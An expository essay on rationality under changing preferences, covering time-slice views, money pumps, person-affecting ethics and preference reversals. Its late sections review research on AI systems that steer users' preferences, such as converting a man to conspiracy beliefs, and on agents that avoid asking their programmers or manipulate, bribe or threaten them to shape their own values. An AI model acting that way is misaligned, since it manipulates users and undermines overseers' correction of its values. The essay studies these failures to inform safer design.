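| The score by one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
| An improvement by every set of preferences the user could have | Often leaves nothing to do |

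The main example is a system that can show a man conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, scoring it at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each further showing at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of his scores, each set by his preferences at the time, it does best to convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead. If it uses his initial preferences, it leaves him alone, but it would keep showing the theories to a man who already believed them and try to restore his belief if he began to doubt.

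Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing, even though he would by then score every step at −10.

Giving all of the user's selves a vote wouldn't protect the man who hates conspiracy theories. Suppose the system exposes him to them every day for ten days, and each day's self scores all ten days with equal weight. His original self contributes −1,000 and the nine believers contribute +9,000, so the total favors the exposure, but only because the system created the believers. Pettigrew's question about how much weight Aneri's police self should have becomes more pressing when someone else can decide whether that self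 will exist.

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight goals either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious to be very useful. They suspect that no definitive standard exists for serving people whose preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people usually manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one. Their small, invented examples show that each goal can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users.

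The last goal in the table, which they proposed themselves, is the closest to a deal between selves. The system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could have. Among the plans that pass, it must choose one that no other plan improves on under some preferences without being worse under others. If we treat the rankings before and after Bob's birth as the preferences, and "u, then y" as the default, this rule picks "v, then x" in the second example, because it is higher in both rankings. In the first Alice and Bob example, every path that is better than the default by one ranking is worse by the other, so the rule gives no reason to depart from the default. It doesn't help Fernando either, since any change from charity to children, or the reverse, is a loss for one of his selves.

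## The view that changing preferences need no repair, and what a certain loss proves

Fernando now wants part of his pension to go to charities, but in retirement he will want it to go to his children. Some philosophers think he has nothing to fix. They hold that rationality governs what a person believes and wants at a single moment, so the younger and older Fernando can disagree and both be rational, just as two people can.

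On this view, a trader who profits from a person's changing preferences has done only what he could do with two people who disagree. Suppose Ann wants the office window shut and Ben wants it open. A shopkeeper sells Ann a lock for £5, then sells Ben the key for £5. The window is open, as it was before, and together they are £10 poorer. Ann may have been wrong about what Ben would do, but it was not irrational of her to want the window shut.

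### Rationality at a moment

Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, defends this view for beliefs. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden claims that what you ought to believe now doesn't directly depend on what you believe at other times, and that you should treat your own past and future opinions as you would treat anyone else's.

One of Hedden's arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates two exact duplicates of her, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. We can work out what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling that question, because we only need to know her evidence. He also argues that being rational means thinking sensibly from your own perspective, and that your perspective consists of your present state of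 mind.

However, people do seem to owe themselves some consistency. Hedden imagines Frank, a physicist who adopts four interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference who hold a dozen different views do not. Hedden attributes this to the physicists at the conference having different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they too ought to agree.

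The article leaves preferences aside, and its explanation is hard to extend to them from beliefs. Hedden can criticise Frank because Hedden thinks that a body of evidence supports exactly one set of opinions. It is much less plausible that only one set of preferences about holidays is rational. If Frank changed his favourite holiday every few hours, each preference might be reasonable, and a theory that applies only to single moments would give no grounds for criticising him.

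In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) tries to explain why such behaviour would seem irrational to us even if there were no diachronic norms, which are requirements on how a person's attitudes fit together over time. In one example, a game show offers you box A, containing a skiing holiday, or box B, containing a beach holiday. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put a $50 voucher in box B. Moments later you would rather ski, so you take box A and lose the voucher.

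On another show, the host has rolled a die to decide which box contains a cruise and which contains a stay on a ranch. You prefer the ranch, which has a five-in-six chance of being in box B, so you put the voucher in box B. Then you learn that the ranch is in box A, so you again take box A and lose the voucher.

In both cases you made a reasonable bet and lost. Doody calculates that putting the voucher with the beach holiday is rational unless you think you will probably change your mind. But you seem irrational only in the case where you switched to skiing. Doody explains that people depend on each other, and so have come to want a flattering but plausible story about themselves, in which they know their own minds and don't lose bets. When you started to prefer skiing, you could have hidden the change by taking the beach holiday and the voucher, but on the other show you could not have hidden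 your bad luck with the die. So by choosing to ski, you acted against a desire you had at that moment, and we can criticise you for this without any rule about consistency over time.

This may explain our reaction, but it gives an agent that doesn't care how it appears no reason to be consistent. Doody answers that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about agents who, for example, care only about money.

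Podgorski objects to Hedden's view more directly in *A Reply to the Synchronist*. He argues that some requirements of rationality apply to processes, and that Hedden's arguments don't apply to these requirements. For instance, working through a proof takes time, and someone may do it badly even if we couldn't find the fault by looking at any one moment.

### Reversals the agent can predict

The comparison with Ann and Ben also leaves out the fact that the hyperbolic agent already knows it will want the 100 on day 30, because this follows from the formula it uses today. If it pays to exchange the 100 for a later 110, knowing that it will pay again to change back, it is paying for something it won't get. So one might say that the fault lies in the agent's present preferences, and that no second agent is involved.

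Such an agent's mistake is to ignore what it knows about the future. Ann would make the same mistake if she bought the lock knowing that Ben would buy the key. A sophisticated agent refuses the exchange but still wants the 110 today, because predicting a later preference is different from having it.

A defender of changing preferences can therefore dismiss any money pump that works only on agents who don't foresee it. A pump would be harder to dismiss if an agent foresaw every offer, chose rationally each time and was still certain to lose.

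### A money pump with three worlds

Many people share Narveson's intuition that it is good to make people happy but neutral to create happy people. *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped* (Shah, 2022) describes three worlds that differ only in what happens to Alice. In the first she never exists, in the second she will be slightly happy, and in the third she will be very happy. Someone who holds both parts of Narveson's intuition will accept the following trades.

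| Trade | Change | Payment | Why the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | No Alice → slightly happy Alice | Gains $0.01 | Creating her is neutral, so the cent decides |
| Improvement | Slightly happy Alice → very happy Alice | Pays $1.00 | She will exist either way, so a better life for her is worth the money |
| Removal | Very happy Alice → no Alice | Gains $0.01 | Whether she exists is neutral, so the cent decides |

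The agent is back in the world without Alice and has lost $0.98.

Giving some value to the creation of happy people doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose a very happy life is worth 2 units, but the agent counts it at only a tenth of that when deciding whether Alice should exist. It will create a slightly happy Alice for nothing and pay 1 unit to make her very happy. It will then accept 0.5 units to return to a world without her, because it counts the loss of her life as only 0.2. It ends up 0.5 units poorer.

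The agent's preferences don't change during these trades. It ranks the worlds in a circle at every moment, so someone who thinks rationality applies only at single moments can still criticise it. The pump works only on an agent that judges each trade separately, as Shah acknowledges. If the agent worked back from the removal trade, it would see that paying the dollar would end with Alice gone and itself $0.98 poorer. It would stop after the creation trade, with a slightly happy Alice and an extra cent. But it would still have no consistent ranking of the three worlds.

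### How person-affecting views escape

Philosophers have developed more careful versions of these beliefs. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley classifies them by whose welfare matters. Commenting on *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, Thornley pointed out that four kinds of view each allow the agent to refuse one of the trades, assuming all the trades take place before Alice would be born.

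*Presentists*, who count only people who exist now, refuse the improvement trade, because Alice doesn't exist yet.

*Necessitarians*, who count only people who will exist whatever the agent chooses, also refuse the improvement trade, because the agent could still choose the world without Alice. But they refuse only if they treat the later removal trade as part of the same choice. If they considered the improvement trade alone, they would count Alice, since she would exist whether or not they paid, and so they would pay. When the removal trade came, her existence would again depend on them, so they would stop counting her and take the cent.

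*Actualists* count everyone who does or will exist in the actual world. They may refuse the removal trade, because if they refuse it, Alice will exist and her happiness will matter far more than a cent. But if they accept it, she never exists, so she doesn't count and they have gained a cent. Either choice seems right once they have made it. Thornley notes that a strong form of actualism can imply that we must create someone if we do create them, and must not if we don't. An actualist can therefore escape the pump, but the view doesn't ensure that they will.

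*Harm-minimisers* want to minimise how far people fall short of the best they could have had, so they refuse the creation trade. A slightly happy Alice would be worse off than she could have been, but not existing wouldn't harm her.

Another commenter gave an example that makes the harm-minimisers' refusal seem reasonable. A selfish millionaire accepts $1,000 to have a child, who will be fairly happy but grow up with no more money than the poorest tenth of American households. This seems wrong because he could give her much more, though it doesn't seem wrong for a family that poor to have a child and give her everything it can.

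Shah accepted that most views in the philosophical literature avoid the pump, but replied that the argument was aimed at the intuitions people usually have. Shah had described three of the four views, all but actualism, to someone new to the subject, who found all three ridiculous. One person's reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests that to avoid the pump, these views move some way from the beliefs that made them attractive.

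Thornley agreed that the pump works against the simpler beliefs, but thought it showed only that people who hold them should adopt a more careful person-affecting view. He then gave an argument from Tomi Francis that also counts against the careful versions and doesn't need a trader. It starts with a hundred people. The first step makes them better off and adds ten billion happy people. The second returns the hundred to where they started, which is slightly worse for them, and makes the ten billion much better off. Each step seems to be an improvement, and together they only add ten billion happy people. If both steps are improvements, adding happy people must be good.

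### If the chance to improve Alice's life comes after her birth

Someone else in the discussion changed the timing. Suppose the agent can create Alice for a cent now but can't pay for the improvement until after she is born.

A presentist who ignores this takes the cent. Once Alice is born she counts, so the presentist pays the dollar, and then refuses the removal trade because it would now mean killing her. A necessitarian does the same, because after the birth nothing the agent does can change the fact that Alice existed. Both end up with a very happy Alice and $0.99 less. This isn't a money pump, since they haven't returned to where they started and are now glad of the result. But before the birth they would have preferred to keep the money and not have Alice.

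If they foresee the offer, they refuse to create Alice, giving up a cent to avoid later spending a dollar. An actualist who creates Alice doesn't change their mind in this way, because Alice counts from the start as someone who will exist. The birth doesn't change a harm-minimiser's mind either. They might create Alice if they believed that slight happiness was the best she could have, and later learn that it wasn't, but that would be a mistake about which options were available.

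A commenter who joined the discussion two years later thought it unreasonable for an ethical view to change its verdict merely because time has passed. Suppose a trader offers a presentist the improvement while Alice's mother is in labour. The presentist has to phone the hospital to ask whether Alice has been born before deciding if her happiness is worth a dollar. Paying the dollar ten years ago was a mistake if Alice is now eight, but not if she is twelve. The commenter also objected to agents that deliberately block their own later choices, but admitted having little argument beyond incredulity.

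In reply, someone sympathetic to person-affecting views pointed out that only presentists have this problem in the hospital. Necessitarians may change their verdict around conception, but that is when they learn which child there will be. They could avoid even that change by treating whichever child is born as the same child for moral purposes.

To illustrate blocking one's own later choices, the reply described someone who would like a child but doesn't want the work of being a good parent. They would rather be a mediocre parent than have no child, because they would be happier and the child would have a decent life. But if they had a child, they would think they ought to be a good parent, and they would rather have no child than do that work. So they remain childless. This prevents them from making a choice they would later have thought right, but it harms nobody else, because there is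 no child to complain.

This is a good defence of people who choose not to create someone, but it doesn't help a presentist who creates Alice and permanently rules out the improvement at the same time. Before Alice is born, the presentist prefers this to refusing the creation trade, because it brings in a cent and avoids paying a dollar. But once Alice exists, she can complain that the presentist deliberately blocked the chance to make her very happy.

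Some person-affecting views have a similar difficulty with past choices. Thornley's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* considers views on which we never have to create a happy person, but if we create exactly one of two possible people, it must be the happier one. Suppose pulling one lever creates Amy, whose life will be barely good, and pulling another prevents the creation of Bobby, whose life would be wonderful. Pulling either lever is permissible when the choices are separate. But if someone ties the levers together, pulling both means choosing Amy over Bobby, which these views forbid.

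One could forbid pulling both levers, even when they are separate, by saying that a person who has already created Amy must now create Bobby, even if Amy was born decades ago. This resembles resolute choice, which Thornley doesn't reject in general but questions here. Amy already exists, and Bobby's life would be just as good whatever happened before, so it is hard to see for whose sake the earlier choice matters.

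### A loss that foresight doesn't prevent

Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, describes a guaranteed loss that an agent can foresee and still suffer. The loss results from combining risk aversion with a preference for pain to be in the past rather than the future, two attitudes that most people consider reasonable. Risk aversion here means a willingness to accept a slightly worse average outcome to narrow the gap between the good and bad outcomes, as people do when they buy fire insurance from a company that expects to profit from it.

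On Monday, a patient goes into hospital for one of two equally likely courses of painful surgery. In the early course, she has a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a one-hour operation on Thursday. In the late course, she has a three-hour operation on Thursday. Each operation causes several days of amnesia, so when she wakes up on Wednesday, she doesn't know whether she had surgery the day before.

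On Monday, the early course is worse because it means five hours of pain to come, while the late course means three. On Wednesday, the early course is better because four of its five hours would already be over, leaving one hour to come instead of three. So on Monday the patient wants to insure herself against the early course, and on Wednesday she wants to insure herself against the late one.

On each day, the hospital offers her a pill that does this but works only if she takes it that day. Monday's pill shortens Thursday's pain by 29 minutes in the early course and lengthens it by 31 in the late course. Wednesday's pill lengthens the pain by 30 minutes in the early course and shortens it by 30 in the late course. If she takes both, she has one more minute of pain whichever course she is on.

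Dougherty doesn't rely on a particular utility function, but a simple one shows how the argument works. Suppose the patient wants to minimize the expected square of the number of minutes of pain still to come, so that long periods of pain count disproportionately. The last two columns of the table give this expected square in thousands.

| Pills she takes | Minutes to come on Monday (early / late course) | Minutes to come on Wednesday (early / late course) | Monday's score | Wednesday's score |
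|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 / 180 | 60 / 180 | 61.2 | 18.0 |
| Monday's only | 271 / 211 | 31 / 211 | 59.0 | 22.7 |
| Wednesday's only | 330 / 150 | 90 / 150 | 65.7 | 15.3 |
| Both | 301 / 181 | 61 / 181 | 61.7 | 18.2 |

On Monday, taking that day's pill improves her score from 61.2 to 59.0 if she won't take Wednesday's pill, and from 65.7 to 61.7 if she will. On Wednesday, taking that day's pill improves her score from 18.0 to 15.3 if she didn't take Monday's, and from 22.7 to 18.2 if she did. So she takes both pills, although on both days she would rather take neither than both.

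Knowing the whole plan in advance doesn't help her. On Monday she can work out by backward induction that she will take Wednesday's pill, but Monday's pill is still worth taking. She maximizes expected utility on both days, so neither choice is irrational under a theory that applies only to single moments.

In Caplin and Leahy's model, discounting the past caused regret but never made the agent break its plan, because the agent knew its past and could no longer affect it. But Dougherty's patient doesn't know which past she had. Wednesday's pill moves pain from one possible past to another, so how much she cares about past pain affects whether she wants to take it.

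### Is the patient irrational?

One reply is that the patient's only problem is her inability to bind herself. If on Monday she could rule out Wednesday's pill, she would avoid the certain loss, though by taking only Monday's pill rather than by refusing both. Taking only Monday's pill is the best outcome on Monday's ranking and the worst on Wednesday's. Dougherty points out that someone with circular preferences could also escape a money pump by binding themselves. If the reply is right, money pumps can't show that circular preferences are irrational either.

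A second reply treats the patient's selves like separate people. Hedden makes this argument about Dutch books that exploit a change in someone's beliefs. He compares the earlier and later selves to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. We don't usually call either player, or the pair, irrational, and Hedden thinks the same is true of one person's selves. People normally care about their future selves more than prisoners care about each other, but he argues that this concern should already be part of their present preferences.

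Dougherty agrees that preferences can change predictably without anyone being irrational, as when someone is liberal in youth and conservative in middle age. But the middle-aged conservative no longer endorses the earlier views, whereas the patient endorses her preferences on both days, because she always thinks it right to care more about pain that is still to come. Dougherty suggests that someone who endorses all of these preferences should act on them as a single agent over time. He concedes that this is less persuasive if a person's selves really are different agents.

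The same criticism would apply to the agent that counts only living people, which follows one rule before and after Bob's birth and endorses both resulting rankings. It wouldn't apply to a smoker who sees the craving as a weakness even while giving in to it.

Dougherty tentatively concludes that it is irrational to prefer pain to be past. He is uncomfortable with this conclusion, because it means we should be indifferent between having root canal surgery in one minute and having already had it. He can't explain why the opposite intuition is so strong if it is mistaken. He also considers saying that risk aversion is irrational, but then buying fire insurance might be irrational too. Saying that only the combination is irrational would preserve both intuitions, but he sees no independent reason why two attitudes that are acceptable alone should be irrational together.

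### What a certain loss proves

The trades that exploit the hyperbolic agent, and the lock and key sold to the agent that counts only living people, work only if the agent doesn't expect the trader to return. They show that ignoring one's own later preferences leads to losses, but not that preferences should stay the same, since an agent can have preferences that change over time and still refuse the trades.

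Shah's three trades also work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead, but looking ahead wouldn't fix the problem they reveal. An agent that ranks the three worlds in a circle can't say which is best, even if nobody offers it a trade. This fault exists at a single moment, so Hedden's view doesn't excuse it.

The patient's extra minute of pain is different because she foresees it and her preferences are consistent on each day. It proves that her selves fail to cooperate when both would gain. To conclude that she is irrational, one has to assume that a person's selves owe each other more cooperation than two different people do, which defenders of the time-slice view deny.

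Even on their view, the patient has a practical reason to change something. On Monday and on Wednesday, she would rather take neither pill than both. If she could make a plan to refuse them and trust herself to keep it, she would be better off by the preferences she has on each day.

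## Whether the agent has learned something or come to want something else

All five views assume that the agent's wants change, but it isn't always clear that they have. A new parent who now puts family before friends may have come to want something different, or may have discovered how much family was worth to her all along. If she has learned something, her earlier self should have welcomed the change, because that self wanted the same thing and knew less about how to get it. If her wants have changed, her later choices may serve her earlier wants less well, so her earlier self had a reason to resist the change.

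People sometimes welcome a change in their standards too. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little. He could come to value it by spending time with a friend whose balance of the two he admires. Pettigrew doubts that the wish settles what Giang should do, because the wish may also change, and Giang could resolve the conflict by giving it up and staying serious.

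### Describing a change as one fixed utility function

Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. You enjoy lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate now, but by Friday you will enjoy chocolate more. You should ask for chocolate, because you want ice cream that you will enjoy when you eat it. That desire stays the same all week, and only the flavour that pleases you changes. Pettigrew's brother once joked that he didn't want to learn to like broccoli because then he would eat it, and he hated it, which overlooks that he would like it by then.

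A fixed utility function can account for many apparent changes of preference if the description of each outcome includes whatever varies. For example, an outcome could be "lemon on a day when I like lemon" instead of just "lemon". The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain addiction and the effects of advertising without supposing that people's underlying tastes change.

The redescription assumes that the agent accepts the fixed function at every date. That is easy to believe about ice cream, but less so about Chinara, another of Pettigrew's characters. She badly wants to have written a novel, and other writers tell her that she will stop caring once she has finished it. If all she ever wanted was to have, at each moment, what she wants at that moment, she would have no reason to start, because she won't have the finished book while she is writing and won't want it afterwards.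 Pettigrew thinks it would be rational for her to write it, so this can't be the right account of what she wants.

Another kind of redescription treats the agent's utilities as estimates of a true value that never changes:

U_t(a) = the sum over j of P_t(j) × V_j(a),

where each V_j is a value function that might be the correct one, and P_t(j) is the probability the agent gives it at time t. Besides a correct function, this assumes that the candidates all measure value on the same scale.

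Pettigrew applies it to Effie, who is 20 and may join the army. One value function gives a soldier's life a value of 9 and the other gives it 1. She thinks they are equally likely to be correct, so she now values that life at 5. Suppose both functions give civilian life 4. (Pettigrew uses 5, but with 4 she has something to lose.) By age 30, she will be 90% confident in one of the functions, and it is equally likely to be either. She will then value a soldier's life at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8.

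Suppose Effie can enlist now or wait and choose at 30, and she loses nothing by waiting. If her utilities are estimates, she should judge each future choice by the better estimate she will have then. If they are simply what she wants, she judges those choices by her present utilities of 5 and 4.

| What Effie's utilities are | Enlist now | Wait and choose at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of a fixed value | 5 | 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.1 |
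| What she wants at the time | 5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.5 |

In the first case, Effie would sacrifice up to 1.1 for the chance to wait. In the second, she would sacrifice up to 0.5 to enlist now and avoid whatever is going to change her mind. In both cases, she has the same preference between the two lives at 20, and her preference at 30 is equally likely to go either way.

The redescription fails in the second case because she would pay to avoid the experience. An agent that is learning about a fixed standard and uses what it learns well doesn't expect free information to make its choices worse, since it could always ignore the information. It may still have other reasons to avoid the information, such as that the news could be painful or that other people could react to the agent's knowing it.

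### When the agent knows which way it will change

Unlike Effie, Pettigrew's Cheragh knows which way her view will shift. If she writes her novel, she will acquire higher literary standards and think the novel poor. If she believes those standards are better informed, she should think now that the novel would be poor, since she already knows it would fall short of them. If she still thinks it would be good, she doesn't accept that the change in her standards would be learning.

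The philosopher Bas van Fraassen applied this idea to beliefs in his Reflection Principle. Your probability for something today should equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to have each. If you are equally likely to end up 60% or 70% confident of rain, you should be 65% confident now.

The principle is sound only if you will reach the later beliefs by learning. As Pettigrew points out, someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident they are floating in outer space, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. Similarly, Fernando can dismiss his later preference for giving his pension to his children if he thinks he will acquire it through an irrational process.

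Fernando's partner Franklin prefers to give to health charities and knows he will later prefer educational ones. He thinks both preferences are reasonable, and he doesn't expect to learn anything in between. His later self will be neither better informed nor confused, so treating his utilities as estimates doesn't tell him which self to follow. Pettigrew also finds it implausible that there is a single correct utility function for people to estimate.

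The agent that counts only living people is more clearly not learning. It knows in advance that Bob's birth will reverse its ranking, so if the reversal came from learning something, it should have changed its ranking already. The hyperbolic agent's switch from preferring 110 to preferring 100 isn't learning either, for the same reason.

### What observers can infer from a reversal

An observer usually sees only what people choose. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, people chose a healthy snack about half the time when choosing a week in advance, but only about a fifth of the time when they could choose again on the day. Researchers often cite this as an example of a preference reversal. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky reproduce these figures in a model where people are perfectly consistent.

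Suppose people feel overfull one day in five. On those days the healthy snack is better for them by 5, and on other days the unhealthy snack is better by 1. Someone who doesn't know how they will feel expects the healthy snack to be better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, so they choose it. If 38% of people don't know how they will feel and the rest do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% choose it on the day. About 30% switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

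Strack and Taubinsky prove that such explanations are almost always available. Their main theorem covers options that lie along a line, such as how much of a task to do today. It assumes that each day the agent has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it on either side. Even when the observer knows the agent's whole ranking in advance and how often each later ranking occurs, the data are compatible with a consistent agent unless the agent ranks some pair of options one way in advance and the other way on every later occasion.

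Even a reversal on 99 occasions out of 100 doesn't rule out consistency, because the remaining occasion might matter more than 99 times as much. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind that has found a reversal every time. When the options don't lie along a line, other patterns can also rule it out, but they are not much easier to find.

The theorem doesn't show that people are consistent, and an explanation that makes one day matter a hundred times as much as the others may be far-fetched. But chance seems to play a large part. One study of food choices that Strack and Taubinsky cite measured twice how likely people were to switch to unhealthier food. The two measurements had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33, so stable differences between people explained 4% to 11% of the variation.

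Strack and Taubinsky also show how much estimates of impatience depend on assumptions about what people learn. In a made-up example, someone plans to do half of a task on a certain day and the rest later, but when the day comes does 45% of it on average. Depending on what the person is assumed to learn and when, the estimated weight on later work relative to immediate work ranges from 0.15, an extreme bias towards the present, to 8.17, an extreme bias towards the future.

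Prices can settle the question when choices can't, because they show how strong a preference is. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to swap an unhealthy snack for a healthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 to have the unhealthy snack instead 80% of the time, and $5 to have the healthy one instead 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is worth only 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them. A consistent person would pay at most this average in advance, so someone who would pay $1 is inconsistent.

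This works only if nothing the person learns in between changes how much they value the money, which is most plausible if they pay much later. The researcher must also know how much different sums are worth to the person, and those values must not depend on which snack the person gets. Strack and Taubinsky think these conditions plausibly hold in an experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, which asked people how much work they would do for money they would receive later.

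But someone who misjudges how often they will feel overfull would also fail the price test, because Strack and Taubinsky count mistaken forecasts as violations of consistency. So the test alone can't show whether a person's wants have changed or the person predicted them wrongly.

### Borrowers whose patience varies

Some loans offer good terms to borrowers who repay early, but many borrowers repay late and pay a penalty. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) explains this familiar pattern without any inconsistency in preferences. An influential account by Heidhues and Kőszegi instead attributes it to present bias in borrowers who overestimate their future self-control.

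In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, the borrower's discount factor varies at random from one period to the next, and the borrower decides in advance what to do for each possible value. In the simplest version, the borrower thinks they may turn out to be patient or impatient, but is always impatient. They choose a loan partly for the terms they would get if they were patient, then always take the money sooner on worse terms. Their preferences are consistent, and they keep to their plan. As the borrower becomes more certain of being patient, the model approaches one in which a present-biased borrower is completely unaware of their bias.

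A borrower could hold this mistaken belief for some time, because they expected that any one period might be an impatient one. But if they thought patient and impatient periods equally likely, the chance of twenty impatient periods in a row would be about one in a million, so an attentive borrower should eventually notice. Chatterjee and Garrett find that part of the pattern remains even when borrowers predict their patience correctly. Borrowers who turn out less patient still get money sooner on worse terms.

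The explanation matters for policy. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's account, people borrow too much and repay too late, judged by their long-run preferences. In Chatterjee and Garrett's model, people often consume too late, because lenders design contracts for borrowers who expect to be patient. If those borrowers' beliefs are correct, a regulator who knows no more than lenders about how patient borrowers are can't make them better off without causing lenders a loss. The model shows that consistent preferences could produce the pattern, but not that real borrowers have them.

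### Agents that learn their values from people

When an artificial agent asks people what it should value, their answers both inform it and change what it pursues. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when such an agent would try to influence what it is taught.

His example, "Cake or Death", takes its name from a comedy sketch. An agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks there is a 50% chance that only cakes are valuable and a 50% chance that only deaths are. It can ask its programmers which is right, but whether it does depends on how it scores its later actions.

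| Values used to score later actions | Ask | Don't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Its present values, split equally | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 1 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| The values it will have by then | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

With its present values, the agent would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid asking, just as Effie would pay to avoid having her mind changed. But when the time comes, its values will have changed and it will want to ask.

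That change in scoring isn't always enough. Suppose the agent has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly split and it scores 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3, and it would make an extra effort to get the answer. Armstrong suggests that a capable agent could ask people when they were tired, use leading questions, or bribe and threaten them.

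The agent has this motive because it treats the programmers' answer as making cakes valuable, rather than as evidence that they already were. If it treated the answer as evidence, it would value cakes as soon as it knew what the programmers would say. Armstrong's first requirement is therefore the Reflection Principle applied to values: no action may change the probability that the agent expects to assign later to any set of values.

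The agent could still gain by avoiding some answers. Suppose it can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It expects the programmers to say that the valuable option is the hard one. If it asks, it will make one of the valuable thing and score 1. If it doesn't, it will make three of the easy thing and score 1.5. Asking doesn't change the probability it expects to give to cakes, which stays at one-half, but the agent avoids asking anyway. Armstrong's full condition is therefore

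E[P(u is correct | h, a)] = P(u is correct | h) for every value function u, action a and fact h.

An agent that meets this condition already knows that if deaths are easy, cakes are valuable, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong didn't know how to build such an agent and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

He also designed an "indifferent" agent, which has no motive to influence the change because it is compensated for it. When the agent switches from u to v, its new utility function is

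v − E[v | it switches] + E[u | it doesn't switch].

Suppose the agent expects to score 10 on u if it doesn't switch and 4 on v if it does. After the switch, its expected total is 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. If it expected to score 40 on v, the total would still be 40 − 40 + 10 = 10. It therefore gains nothing by blocking the switch, speeding it up or steering it towards values that are easier to satisfy. Armstrong sends the instruction to switch through a device with a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so that the last term, the expected score on u without a switch, has a meaning.

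Before the switch, the agent acts as if its values will never change. If it can increase u by 5 now or by 6 later, it waits, even when it knows it will no longer care about u by then, and like a naive chooser it gets neither. It would also sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a slight gain in what it values now. Armstrong says this follows from the design but may be undesirable. He cites work by Soares and colleagues suggesting that the agent might not preserve the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents that lack it.

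Later work hasn't removed the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals in 2024 and found none that was both safe from undesirable influence and very useful.

### Experiences that people can't judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences, such as becoming a parent, that can teach people something and change what they want at the same time. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they couldn't have learned without it, such as what it is like to see red, and *personally transformative* if it changes their values.

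Paul argues that some people can't choose rationally whether to become parents if this requires them to compare expected utilities, because they can't know how much they will value being a parent until they are one. Pettigrew replies that they can treat their own future utility as one more thing they are uncertain about. Suppose 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. Someone with no better evidence about themselves can expect

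0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8,

so if remaining childless is worth 0, they should do that.

Paul objects that people who choose this way are alienated from their decision, because they rely on other people's values instead of their own. Pettigrew answers that the figures give these people evidence about how they themselves would value being a parent. Someone who follows the majority on a moral question has no such evidence about their own values.

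Sarah Moss thinks that rational decisions must rest on knowledge, and that statistics about parents in general don't give you knowledge about yourself if people like you might be different. This is a good reason to look for figures on similar people, but a ban on using general statistics seems too strict, since it would also seem to rule out buying life insurance on the basis of average death rates.

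Paul proposes choosing according to whether you want to discover what the experience is like. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out everything else that matters about the outcome. Curiosity may be a good enough reason to try an unfamiliar fruit, but someone who chooses to have a child has to live with that choice for decades.

Pettigrew's reply deals with the uncertainty, but not with whose values should count. A parent who reports a value of 10 may have discovered how good parenthood was for someone like them, or may have become someone who likes it, and the figures are the same in both cases. If parenthood changes a person's values, someone deciding whether to have children still has to ask how much weight their later values deserve. Pettigrew answers that question with his weighted sum.

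The earlier blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* argues that whether your present or future values should count depends on the kind of value involved. For passing pleasures, such as a trip to a water park in twenty years, the tastes you will have at the time should count, but for moral questions your present judgement should. If you can choose today which immigration policy will apply in twenty years, you should choose the one you now think right, even if you expect to drift towards one you now think wrong.

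For lasting commitments, the preferences of every present and future self should count. Suppose you can take a dream job abroad in twenty years, but doing so will end a close friendship. For the next twenty years, you will prefer the plan with the job by 2 units a year. For the thirty years after that, you will prefer a lifelong friendship by 3 units a year. The totals are 40 units for the job and 90 for the friendship, so the friendship is the better choice.

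The rule for moral questions depends most on whether a change of mind comes from learning. If you expected to change your mind about immigration because you would discover new facts, you should already have moved towards the later view. Since you still reject that view, you evidently don't expect the change to come from learning. But you could be wrong, and then choosing the policy today would prevent your better-informed later self from correcting it.
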